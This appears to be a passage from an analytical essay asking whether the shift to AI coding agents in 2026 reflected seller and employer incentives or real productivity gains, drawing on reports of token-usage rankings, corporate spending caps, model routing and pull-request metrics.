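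Cursor 3, the interface built around agents, came out after the reversal and so can't have caused it. But a seller can cite high use under one default as a reason for the next. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif, two of the company's founders, justify the redesign partly by saying that agents now write most of their own code.

### From usage targets to spending caps

Employers also pushed people towards heavy use. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked staff by the number of tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Staff called the race to use as much as possible "tokenmaxxing". One person at an unnamed business spent more than $150,000 in a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monthly spending reached $7,500 per employee at the companies that used AI most heavily.

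Amazon dropped its ranking of employees by token use after finding that they were wasting tokens to climb it, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the budget cuts. Token counts at a company with such a ranking are a poor measure of what agents are worth.

By June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting AI use. Uber had spent its entire annual AI coding budget by April, and one of its senior executives said the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost. 钛媒体's *AI限额200美元，马斯克不养Boris*, another Chinese report, adds Tesla, Citi and Adobe to the list. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple lowered some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day in October.

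| Employer | Spending cap per person | Approximate monthly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $200 a week | $870 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each tool | $1,500 for each tool |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |

These caps are evidence against unlimited use, but they still allow heavy use. Tesla's limit, the lowest of the three, is about 45 times the $19 monthly price of a Copilot Business subscription. An employer that saw no benefit in agents could have gone back to completion at a small fraction of the cost. AT&T moved furthest in that direction by restricting some employees' access to Copilot.

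Most of the other savings came from using cheaper models. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% this way. The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies increasingly send only their hardest requests to the most expensive models. These employers seem to doubt the need for the best model on every task more than the usefulness of agents. Databricks, a data software company, set no limit for its engineers.

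Anthropic's revenue also grew by more than $30 billion a year between May and October despite the caps, though new customers could have made up for cuts by older ones. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this slow for the company and mainly blames its models, which he says had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use. If he is right, customers care about which model they use as well as how convenient it is.

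Agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled between March and September, even though Copilot began charging by tokens in June. That share includes Claude Code, Codex and other agents, so some developers may have switched from Copilot to a cheaper one.

Continued payment is weaker evidence of value when the buyer can't see the bill. In *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, Hale (2026) reports that many companies don't know how much they spend on AI coding, and cites a forecast that the cost will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. A developer whose employer pays may find it convenient to use a $10 run to save two minutes, even though it is a bad purchase for the company.

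### Saved attention

Convenience is a benefit when it frees time for other work. The developers in METR's trial who refused to work without AI and the students who preferred an agent weren't responding to a seller's prices, but they may have preferred these tools for comfort as much as for output.

Developer surveys, such as METR's in May 2026, have the same limitation, and respondents can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Employers have to count finished work to know whether saved attention produces more of it.

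### What incentives can and can't explain

Incentives almost certainly sped up the move to agents. Sellers changed defaults and offered long agent runs below cost, and employers rewarded people for using agents. Google's experiment with an extra button showed that design can raise use without any change to the model. Nobody has measured how many months or years sooner the move happened because of these incentives and design choices.

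Incentives also inflated some of the reported gains. Cursor's "productivity index" is based on AI edits per developer, which nearly tripled during 2026, and median pull request size, which more than doubled. The company treats these increases as evidence that developers are shipping more. But the index has no comparison group, and a larger pull request may only mean wordier code and more work for the reviewer. Employers' targets can also distort the figures. At the company that aimed to double its pull requests, the increase in pull requests per developer was more than twice what the researchers attributed to AI.

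It is much harder to argue that the sellers' incentives explain the gains. Hidden tests determined whether the benchmark patches passed, so neither a default setting nor a price could have produced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's large gain from an agent loop on the Rust tasks.

Cursor's new default is useful evidence because it moved people to the agent whether or not they had asked for one. Sarkar found that companies merged more pull requests after the change, which suggests that the agent was more useful than the modes it replaced. However, a new model released in the same month may account for part of the increase, and some of the rest may have come from no longer having to copy code and error messages by hand. A seller could find out how much came from this convenience by putting a fixed pipeline and an agent behind the same button, with the same model, and comparing how much work people finish.
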